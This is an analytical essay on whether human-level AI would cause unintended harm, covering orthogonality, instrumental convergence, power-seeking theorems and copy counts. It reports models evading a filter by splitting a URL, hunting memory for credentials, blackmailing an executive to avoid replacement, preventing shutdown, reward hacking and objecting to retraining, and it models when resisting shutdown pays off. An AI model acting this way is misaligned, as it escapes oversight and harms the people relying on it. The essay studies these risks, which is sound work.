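Unlike the AI in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a human-level AI would understand what the people who gave it a task wanted. If they asked it to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level, it would know that they didn't want it to flood the town below. Some critics think this knowledge would prevent gross accidents, because an AI that ignored something so obvious would not be intelligent.

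### The objection that a smart machine would know better

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this argument in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Besides the dam, Pinker discusses an AI that turns all matter into paper clips because somebody told it to make them, and one that puts everybody on a dopamine drip to maximise happiness. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people who are clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people asked it to do. In Pinker's view, intelligence includes interpreting a speaker's intentions in context and balancing conflicting goals, so engineers could not leave these abilities out and still have an intelligent machine.

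This objection is strongest against the strict definition of human-level AI. An AI that can do every intellectual task can work out what an instruction means, including the parts nobody stated, so an AI that floods a town because it misread a request doesn't meet the definition. The objection is weaker if "human-level" means most tasks, because interpreting people might be one of the tasks the AI fails.

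Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, considers an AI that tries to maximise human pleasure by putting people on a dopamine drip against their will. He points out that the scenario works only if the AI answers that it doesn't care when its programmers tell it that the plan comes from a design error. He calls the assumption behind this answer the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility: once the AI has reached a conclusion, nothing can make it doubt the reasoning that led there. But the AI would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short. Loosemore argues that no coherent system could follow the doctrine while knowing that it makes mistakes.

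Loosemore blames designs in which the AI stores its goal as an explicit statement and searches for the actions that best satisfy it. He prefers systems made of many simple elements, which adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints. The goal is spread over all the elements, so a mistake in one place does less damage. Loosemore notes that nobody had built a human-level AI of the first kind, whereas about seven billion people already had minds of the second kind.

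### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Defenders of the claim reply that the nanny and its programmers can agree on every fact. Suppose its program selects whichever action produces the most pleasure. The nanny may know that its programmers meant something else and will be horrified, but this knowledge doesn't change how much pleasure the drip produces, so it doesn't change which action the program selects. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a post responding to Loosemore, points out that an AI can doubt its beliefs without thinking its goal could be mistaken. The nanny can doubt whether the drip produces the most pleasure and still choose whatever it thinks does.

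An obvious remedy is to tell the AI to do what people mean. Loosemore discusses a version proposed by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considered adding code that checks the AI's plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore objects that an AI that has to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone. He is right if asking is a fixed rule. But if the AI is only trying to maximise approval, rewiring brains is an efficient way to get more of it. Developers also have to choose between these designs before the AI is clever enough to tell them which to choose.

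The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the reply in 2012. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on an axis at right angles to it.

Pinker accepts something very similar. He writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", and that an AI could be like the shmoos, cartoon creatures who cleverly barbecue themselves for people to eat. He uses this to argue that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone. But if goals are separate from intelligence, a clever machine also need not care about the town below the dam. His argument about interpretation shows only that the AI would know what flooding the town would mean to people.

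The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. If $i$ is a level of intelligence and $g$ a final goal, it says that nearly every pair $(i,g)$ describes an agent that could exist. It doesn't say that

$$P(g\mid i)=P(g),$$

which would mean that an AI's intelligence tells us nothing about its likely goals. A person can be tall and light, but tall people are usually heavier than short ones. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people move from the possibility claim to a much stronger one, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. This is a fair complaint. The thesis is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a human-level AI is bound to be kind, but it doesn't tell us how likely an AI is to be unkind when a company has trained it on human writing and human feedback.

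### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis in one sense of "intelligence". They object to how people use it in the argument that AI could wipe out humanity, which they reconstruct like this:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people could not then control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
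3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

In the first premise, "superintelligence" means more of the general intelligence that people have. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. When a word changes meaning partway through an argument, the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, feathers are light in weight and nothing light in color is dark, but it doesn't follow that no feathers are black.

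Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful. Somebody brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, so an AI that surpasses people at all kinds of thinking should be able to do the same. A defender would have to say that the AI can't or wouldn't reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the change. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

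If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Today's chess programs are superhuman but harmless because they never consider anything outside the board. The dangerous chess computer in the risk literature, by contrast, works out that it would win more often with extra electricity or with its opponents dead. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, and compare it to the difference between a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, and a general, who may decide that a battle isn't worth winning. They see no reason why the widening should stop at a convenient point. Yet in the scenarios, a superintelligent Go program can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but can never conclude that keeping promises is better than breaking them or that some things are more important than Go.

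In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He separates being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. The Go program can consider whether keeping promises is better. But intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise that doesn't change the number of wins is not better, and a very intelligent program will see that.

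Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a bad goal in place. An AI deciding whether to change its goal needs a standard for comparing goals, and it uses its current goal. An AI whose goal is to produce paper clips will judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would lead to more paper clips. Usually it wouldn't, so the AI will keep its goal. Häggström gives an exception in which a more powerful AI offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paper clips if the first AI switches, and threatens to destroy every paper clip it finds if the first AI refuses. The first AI then switches because doing so leads to more paper clips.

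Häggström admits that this reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of this kind. People don't seem to have one. We have many goals and no master goal to settle conflicts between them, and thinking about them can change how much each one matters. An AI that learned from human writing might be more like us than like the paper-clip maximiser. So Häggström's reply shows how a very intelligent AI could keep a bad goal, but not that the AIs people build would.

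This still answers much of Müller and Cannon's case. The ability to reflect removes the danger only if an intelligent AI would reliably revise its goals in a direction that is good for people, and would do so before it did any damage. The human example shows only that revision sometimes happens. Müller and Cannon have found a real gap in the argument as they state it, but filling it requires only a premise about what AIs are likely to do, which is much weaker than a proof that they can't reflect.

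Müller and Cannon's criticism matters even less for the claim that human-level AI would cause serious unintended harm, because they conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly.

### Whether moral reasoning makes an AI behave morally

If "every intellectual task" is meant literally, it includes moral reasoning, which judges and doctors are paid partly to do well. But a test of moral reasoning mainly measures whether the answers are good. A historian can explain why an insult obliged an eighteenth-century gentleman to fight a duel without wanting to fight one. An AI might similarly know human morality as a set of facts about humans, without being motivated to follow it.

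Häggström identifies three assumptions that would have to be true together for moral ability to guarantee moral behaviour:

- Moral realism: there are objective moral truths.
- Moral cognitivism, as he uses the term: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Moral internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers disagree about all three. David Hume thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, while Immanuel Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom as saying that Hume's view can support the orthogonality thesis but that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if moral beliefs always motivate us a little, other motives can be stronger, as when people break promises they know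 they should keep.

People who know what is right but do something else are the best evidence about human-level AI, because they have human-level intelligence. Perhaps a mind far beyond ours could not act this way, but human-level intelligence is not enough to rule it out.

Müller and Cannon consider whether the risk argument could still work if an AI had moral insight but no moral motivation. They say this possibility would need its own substantial defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. That may be a problem for the philosophical argument, but it makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust an AI to run a dam.

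The chance that the Tall Order is true reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If the Tall Order has probability $q$ of being true, and its truth would prevent all catastrophes, a risk of $r$ falls to $(1-q)r$. With invented figures of $q=0.3$ and $r=0.1$, the risk falls from 10% to 7%. But even if the Tall Order is true, it might not prevent all catastrophes. If objective morality required as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral AI might turn all matter, including us, into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom has suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure.

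There may also be a middle position, which Häggström credits to the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. The orthogonality thesis suggests that an AI revising its goals could settle on almost any goal, while the Tall Order suggests that it could settle on only one. If there are a moderate number of stable goals, developers don't have to get an AI's goals exactly right, as long as they start it close enough to a good goal that it reaches that goal through its own reflection.

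### Language models and the literal-minded machine

In the older scenarios, programmers write a goal into the machine, and the machine learns what people mean only later. Language models first learn from human writing what people mean by "happy" or "a favour", and training by reward then teaches them to act as assistants. A user's instruction is text that the model interprets using what it has learned about why people write such things, not the model's objective. If asked how to make people as happy as possible, a current chatbot will probably recommend friendship and exercise rather than dopamine drips.

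Language models are also closer to the design Loosemore preferred than to the one he criticized, since they are neural networks and no single line of code states their goal. He correctly expected such systems to take a lot of context into account. He also expected them to be safe, but his own example of the design is people, who often do harm that they fully understand.

Some observers go further and say that current models usually do what people intend as well as understand it. They see this as evidence against the older fears, and they have a point. If a model already has a concept of what the user wants, training only has to connect that concept to the model's actions, which should be easier than defining the concept in code. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers don't need to get all of an AI's values right, because the most important motivation for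 safety is to reject rogue behaviour.

However, training might lead an AI to pursue the wrong concept, such as what the grader will accept. The models that METR caught reward hacking understood the request and took a shortcut anyway.

### Signs that a model recognises forbidden actions

In June 2026, Anthropic looked for this kind of knowledge inside a new model, which it released in two versions called Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, says the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals and is "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them".

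The evidence comes from activations, the numbers that a model's units produce as it processes text. Anthropic trained detectors for activation patterns associated with dishonesty, reward hacking and other concerns, and ran them on records of the model's training. Another tool translated activations into short English descriptions. An AI investigator then used these tools on the worst cases, including some from other tests, and looked for conflicts between the descriptions and the model's stated reasoning.

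In one case, the model needed figures from a web page, but its instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter blocked its first attempt. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable. It then split the web address into fragments, which hid it from the filter. The tool described this step as a "deliberate partial-URL hack". In another case, the model described a nonexistent image in detail, and the tool repeatedly described the model as making the content up.

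Anthropic warns that some of the translation tool's output may also be made up. Even accurate output shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that the model is reasoning about the idea or acting on it. A locksmith who lets a customer back into her own house may think about burglary without believing that he is committing one. During one test, the model calmly refused to consent to retraining and said it would not sabotage anything, while the tool produced phrases about "weighing sabotage". Since the whole conversation was about the model's autonomy and its objections to retraining, those phrases may reflect only the topic.

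The web address case is more convincing because the model's behaviour points to the same conclusion. There is little reason to cut an address into pieces except to get it past a filter. But even this case doesn't show that the model thought it was doing wrong, since it could know that a filter forbids something without believing that the filter is right. The examples also don't show how often the model recognises that an action is forbidden and holds back, because Anthropic looked mainly at runs where something seemed to have gone wrong.

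Anthropic had found similar signs in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026), published in April, describes a version that lacked the credentials for a task and searched another program's memory for them. Patterns linked to security risks and unsafe code became active as it searched, but Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong. When a safety filter blocked a different action, the model planned a workaround, and the translation tool's output suggested that the model considered this legitimate. In a third case, a bug had removed the tool for deleting files, so the model emptied them instead. A pattern that Anthropic had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, although emptying the files was a valid solution.

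To find out whether a pattern affects behaviour, researchers can strengthen or weaken it and run the model again. Anthropic did this with the "unsafe and risky code" pattern in the credentials case. When the researchers weakened it, the model didn't consider searching the memory and tried to do the job by ordinary means. When they strengthened it a lot, the model often refused to continue and said that the task was unsafe. In some other cases, strengthening a similar pattern moderately made the bad action more likely, and only a larger increase led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that such patterns carry both the idea of the action and a sense that it is bad, so a weak signal can lead the model to consider the action without stopping it from going ahead.

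Anthropic also found that early versions of Mythos Preview took fewer destructive actions when they thought first, apparently because thinking made the risks more prominent. Strengthening patterns linked to calm made the model think less and take more destructive actions, while strengthening patterns linked to caution had the opposite effect. Unlike the paper-clip maximiser's knowledge of human wishes, the model's knowledge of the risks could prevent harm, but only when it had enough influence on what the model did next.

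## Whether capable agents would seek power and resist correction

Anthropic's models broke rules to finish particular tasks. A more general worry is that an agent with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals would converge on the same means. If the claim is true, a small error in an AI's objective could do great harm, because the AI would have a reason to prevent people from fixing the error.

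### The same means to different ends

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that an AI with a harmless goal could still cause harm. He expected almost any sufficiently advanced system to improve itself, protect its goals from modification, protect itself from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, and he hoped that careful design could do so.

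Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, preferred to talk about reasons. The word "drive" suggests an urge, and people have no urge to file their tax returns, although filing them prevents trouble that would get in the way of most other aims. Bostrom's list of things that almost any intelligent agent would have reason to pursue is similar to Omohundro's:

- Survival. If an agent's goal concerns the future, it can usually do more for that goal by still being there.
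- Keeping its goals. An agent that wants paper clips expects fewer of them if somebody gives it a different goal.
- Better thinking and better technology, which make most plans more likely to work.
- Resources. Matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust its promises, and an agent with good advisers may not need to be clever. An agent may also stop needing some of its intelligence, like the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain once it has attached itself permanently to a suitable rock.

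Even a modest goal can lead an agent to seek unlimited resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paper clips. The designer's only mistake was not specifying that being fairly sure of the count is enough. Once the agent has made the clips, it can use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

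Resistance to correction makes such mistakes much more harmful. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can limit the damage from an incomplete objective by changing it in time. Suppose a faulty objective costs a company $1,000 an hour. If somebody notices after a day and switches the agent off, the company loses $24,000. If the agent keeps itself running for a year, the company loses nearly $8.8 million. Unlike a badly designed bridge, such an agent is in what Carlsmith describes as an adversarial relationship with the people who want to stop it.

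### The power-seeking theorem

Knowing nothing about an agent's goals might lead us to expect it to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or continue and then choose any of three other outcomes. We represent our ignorance by drawing the value it gives each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, so continuing is best with probability 3/4. If the agent could choose from 99 outcomes by continuing, the probability would be 99%.

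The result doesn't depend on which distribution we use. Any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of these, and continuing is better in the other 18.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) applies this kind of counting to a much larger class of problems, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. For any set of rewards, the paper considers every way of swapping the rewards among the states. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every starting set of rewards, it beats the alternative in at least as many of these versions as it loses.

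They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ on. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

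The theorem about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle permanently in any of several other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's real scoring.

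The theorem has several important limits:

- It describes optimal agents. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complicated environments, though *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results about power to agents that come close enough.
- The agent always knows which state it is in, which is rarely true outside games.
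- "Power" means having good options, and an agent can have those without controlling anybody. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it.
- The counting gives every permutation of the rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues recognise that some are more likely in practice, because designers try to choose good rewards.

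### What follows if goals are random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent AI would have random desires, and finds that most of Bostrom's list would not follow. If an agent chooses once between two acts and has no choices afterwards, random desires are equally likely to favour either act. The 3/4 in the four-outcome case comes entirely from the agent's later choice among three outcomes.

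Gallow accepts that random desires favour acts that leave more choices for later and, for much the same reason, often favour keeping one's goals. Suppose an agent can keep its present goals and then choose between tea and coffee, or accept new goals that will make it choose tea. If it also cares which goals it has, there are three possible outcomes: tea with the old goals, coffee with the old goals, and tea with the new ones. If its desires are drawn at random as before, keeping its goals is best with probability 2/3. This is the part of Gallow's analysis most favourable to Bostrom, and it bears directly on whether people could correct a faulty AI by retraining it.

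But an agent can sometimes keep more choices open by risking its life. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires that sticks to its plans is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing leads to more possible futures. Similarly, an AI that got rid of humanity might have fewer choices afterwards, since we face many decisions only because we deal with other people.

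Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, yet few people try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, if an AI only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one option lets an agent with random goals do everything another option does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival fits this pattern fairly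 well, because a surviving agent could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

However, real options rarely contain one another so neatly. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent must choose between two abilities. One lets it rule out any single outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. Which ability is better depends on what the agent values:

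| Agent's values | Ruling out one outcome | Raising the chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1 and three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will choose. The proof uses examples in which an agent that is easy to please wants to avoid a single bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of a single good outcome.

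The predictions are strongest for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because that power would let it bring about almost any outcome its other options offer. They are much weaker in a world where even the most powerful individuals have strong rivals and seeking power is risky. A single human-level AI would enter such a world, so Tarsney's defence supports worries about superintelligence much better than worries about human-level AI.

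The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that even a sound theorem about random goals would leave most of the argument for catastrophe unproved. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

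Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't establish the last of these claims. But serious unintended harm requires much less than permanently disempowering humanity. An agent that disabled its off-switch while emptying a company's accounts would do serious harm without seeking power over the rest of the world.

Another objection is to the counting itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem's own counting implies that most agents would go there. In the four-outcome case, replacing the one shutdown outcome with six would raise the probability that shutdown is best from 1/4 to 2/3.

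A defender could reply that a clever agent would recognize this trick and treat the six ways of being off as the same. That seems correct, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If an agent can regard six states as one, we can't predict whether it will avoid shutdown just by counting the states on each side, and we need to know what it cares about.

### Whether training resembles a random draw

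The dispute is therefore about how training shapes an AI's goals. Tarsney says he has given no argument for treating future AIs' goals as random or nearly random. Gallow thinks it is reasonable to expect that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any one of the countless other things it could want.

Thorstad compares an AI with a man who can help an old woman across the road or rob her. Suppose he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but his upbringing made him very unlikely to end up with them swapped. If blackmail and murder were also options, far more permutations of his values would favour crime, but he wouldn't be much more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, good training might make dangerous goals rare in AIs, however many such goals are possible.

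Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to infect everybody with tumours to speed up the research. Thorstad presents this as evidence that language models have learned something about right and wrong. It is reasonable evidence that the model didn't interpret its instructions literally, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do, since the models that METR tested also disavowed cheating when asked and cheated anyway.

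The best reply to Thorstad is that even if training works and an agent wants exactly what its developers intended, which is to finish the tasks people give it, it would still have some reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown would prevent it from finishing. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell has put it, a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Even Gallow's milk-fetching agent has some reason to avoid being switched off on the way to the shop. Companies mostly want agents to pursue goals that take time and resources, so trained goals might be worse than random ones in this respect.

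This reason is not necessarily decisive, because developers can also train an agent to value accepting correction. How strongly it must do so depends on what else it values. In the four-outcome case, let the values be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the agent give an extra value $d$ to accepting shutdown. Continuing is then still best with probability

$$P(d)=\frac34-d+\frac{d^4}{4},\qquad 0\le d\le 1.$$

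The probability falls from 75% to about 50% with $d=0.25$, and to about 27% with $d=0.5$. It reaches zero only when $d=1$, where accepting correction matters as much to the agent as the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. So training an agent to care somewhat about correction would help a lot, but it wouldn't guarantee that the agent accepts correction when much is at stake.

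### How much ability resistance takes

An agent needs little intelligence to see that it can't finish its task after being shut down. Bostrom thinks that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise reasons of this kind, but a language model doesn't have to work them out itself, because people have written about them for years. An AI could therefore understand the argument well before it has human-level ability at everything.

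Acting on a motive to seek power or resist correction is harder than having one. The agent has to keep a plan going, perhaps for weeks, and an agent like GPT-5, which scored zero on storing new memories, could do this only with outside help such as saved notes. The agent may also have to defeat people who control the electricity, the passwords and other AI systems. This might be beyond a single AI with the abilities of one competent person, though many fast copies could do more.

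An agent's chance of success also affects whether it has any reason to try. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* treats an attempted takeover as a rational choice only if the AI sees at least some realistic chance of success. The formula above can show the effect. Suppose that accepting shutdown has no extra value, but that resisting costs the agent $c$ whether or not it works, and works with probability $q$. If it fails, people shut the agent down anyway. Let $m$ be the value of the best of the three outcomes and $u$ the value of shutdown. Resisting is then worthwhile if

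$$q(m-u)>c,$$

which is the same as requiring $m-u$ to be greater than $c/q$. We can therefore use the earlier formula with $d=c/q$. Here are the results for an invented cost of 0.05.

| Chance that resisting works | Probability that resisting is best |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 5% | 0% |

The agents in the bottom row accept shutdown whatever their goals are, because they would lose more than they would gain by resisting. We therefore can't infer from their good behaviour what they would do if they had a better chance of resisting successfully. Bostrom makes the same point about an AI whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It may cooperate with people as long as cooperation produces more digits, but its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if destroying humanity would produce more.

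The table also shows why "human-level" is too vague to predict whether an AI would succeed, since that depends on the opposition as well as on the AI. An AI that had no hope against a government might easily outwit one distracted employee assigned to watch it. If the AI were running a power grid, preventing its own shutdown just once could be enough to cause a serious accident.

### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

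Some current models resist shutdown or replacement in artificial tests. In June 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 16 models from several companies each managed email for a fictional firm. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and several competitors' models did so in most runs.

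The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures don't estimate how often blackmail would happen in a real office. The models may also have detected that the situation was artificial. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that the situation was a test. This makes it less likely that the model was just playing along with an obvious fiction, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate.

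Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. Models worked through basic mathematics problems and learned partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes prevented the shutdown even when their instructions told them to allow it. They did so up to 97% of the time, and the rate varied greatly with the wording of the instructions. This may not mean that the models valued their own survival, because training had rewarded them for finishing problems and the shutdown would have stopped them. Russell's coffee argument still applies, since it requires only that an agent is trying to finish its task.

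Jose and Stastny's experiment suggests that an agent with bad habits might resist correction without having worked out that survival would help it achieve its goals. Their cheating models did worse on a set of tests that included whether they resisted a new monitoring system, although nobody had trained them to avoid monitoring. But the average score doesn't show how much the models resisted oversight in particular, and the experiment used an older model. An agent might also object to correction without resisting it, as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 said they would when faced with retraining.

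## How copies and speed change what human-level ability can do

Very few people have caused a catastrophe by accident on their own. One person can do only a few things at a time, has to sleep, and usually has colleagues who notice serious mistakes. An AI with one person's abilities might therefore seem about as dangerous as one new employee.

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, that whoever built one human-level AI could immediately run hundreds of millions of copies of it. He compared the copies to a population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as humanity, who try to bring down our civilization over the internet. He considered only whether the AIs could do this, not why they would want to. Large numbers of copies would also multiply ordinary mistakes, even if no AI wanted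 power.

### Counting the copies

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. A language model, for example, processes vastly more text in training than one copy would read or write in a year. The computers used for training can therefore run a great many copies afterward.

Let $C$ be the number of operations (single steps of arithmetic) that training takes, $r$ the number of operations per second that one copy needs to work at human speed, and $Y$ the number of seconds in a year. The computing power that trained the system could then run

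$$N=\frac{C}{r\,Y}$$

copies for a year. Karnofsky took $C=10^{30}$ and $r=10^{14}$, using a report by Cotra that estimated how much computing human-level AI might need. A year has about $3.15\times10^{7}$ seconds, so

$$N=\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\times 3.15\times 10^{7}}\approx 3.2\times10^{8},$$

or about 320 million copies. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. If training took only three months, the same computers could run nearly 1.3 billion copies at once.

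The answer depends heavily on $r$, which nobody knows for a system that doesn't exist yet. If each copy needs a thousand times as much computing power, the number of copies falls from 320 million to 320,000. We can do the same calculation for computers that already exist. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second at best, which gives the last column of the table.

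| Operations per second for each copy | Copies on Karnofsky's training computers | Copies on all the world's AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{14}$ | 320 million | 200 million |
| $10^{15}$ | 32 million | 20 million |
| $10^{16}$ | 3.2 million | 2 million |
| $10^{17}$ | 320,000 | 200,000 |

The lower rows are worth taking seriously because many of the best current models do better when they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes each answer more expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost as much as nearly 1,500 human attempts. The first human-level system might be similarly expensive, and its owner could then run far fewer copies until somebody made it more efficient.

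Epoch's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI could deploy tens of millions of "digital workers", but only on the narrow set of tasks that its models could already do. The estimate compares the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's computers could process each day with the number that a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. This supports Karnofsky's point about the number of copies, but not the assumption that each copy can do everything a remote worker can.

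A company's chips also have other uses. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that an AI company might spend 60% of its computing power on customers, 30% on training its next model and 10% on experiments. Copies that did AI research would have to take chips from those experiments. If their ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers, the company would do best to run no copies for research. That is a good reason to doubt that human-level AI would speed up AI research very quickly. It is a weaker reason to doubt that there would be many copies, since customers would pay for copies that did ordinary office work.

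Even 320,000 copies would outnumber Google's staff. They could run the control rooms of every power company in a large country, though they could not overpower humanity by numbers alone.

### Speed and shared knowledge

Owners can also use computing power to run fewer copies faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for the near future, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. The forecast is about superintelligent AI, but speed would matter for human-level AI too. A million copies at that speed do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed. They can also finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner if each step depends on the last, because the slower copies can't work on those steps at the same time.

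An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person would do a 40-hour week of thinking in 48 minutes. Somebody who checked on it once a day would find 30 weeks of work each time. So Wiener's worry that machines will act before people understand what the machines are doing would apply even if the AI reasoned no better than a person. The AI would still have to wait for deliveries, laboratory results and people's replies, so speed would help most with work done entirely on computers.

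Copies also don't need to be taught individually. It takes years to train a surgeon, and the surgeon can't transfer the skill to a thousand colleagues overnight. If a developer improves a model, every copy can have the improvement as soon as the developer replaces the old version.

### The same mistake everywhere

Copies of a model also share its flaws. Suppose 1,000 power companies each employ an operator who has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a blackout in any year. If the operators make mistakes independently, they will cause one blackout a year on average, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is about one in nine million.

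Now suppose the companies all use copies of one AI, and some rare event, such as an unusual kind of solar storm, makes every copy take the same wrong action. If the event happens once in 1,000 years, the average is still one blackout a year. But there will typically be 999 years with no blackouts and one year when all 1,000 regions lose power together. That is much worse than 1,000 separate blackouts, because a region usually relies on crews and electricity from its neighbours to recover.

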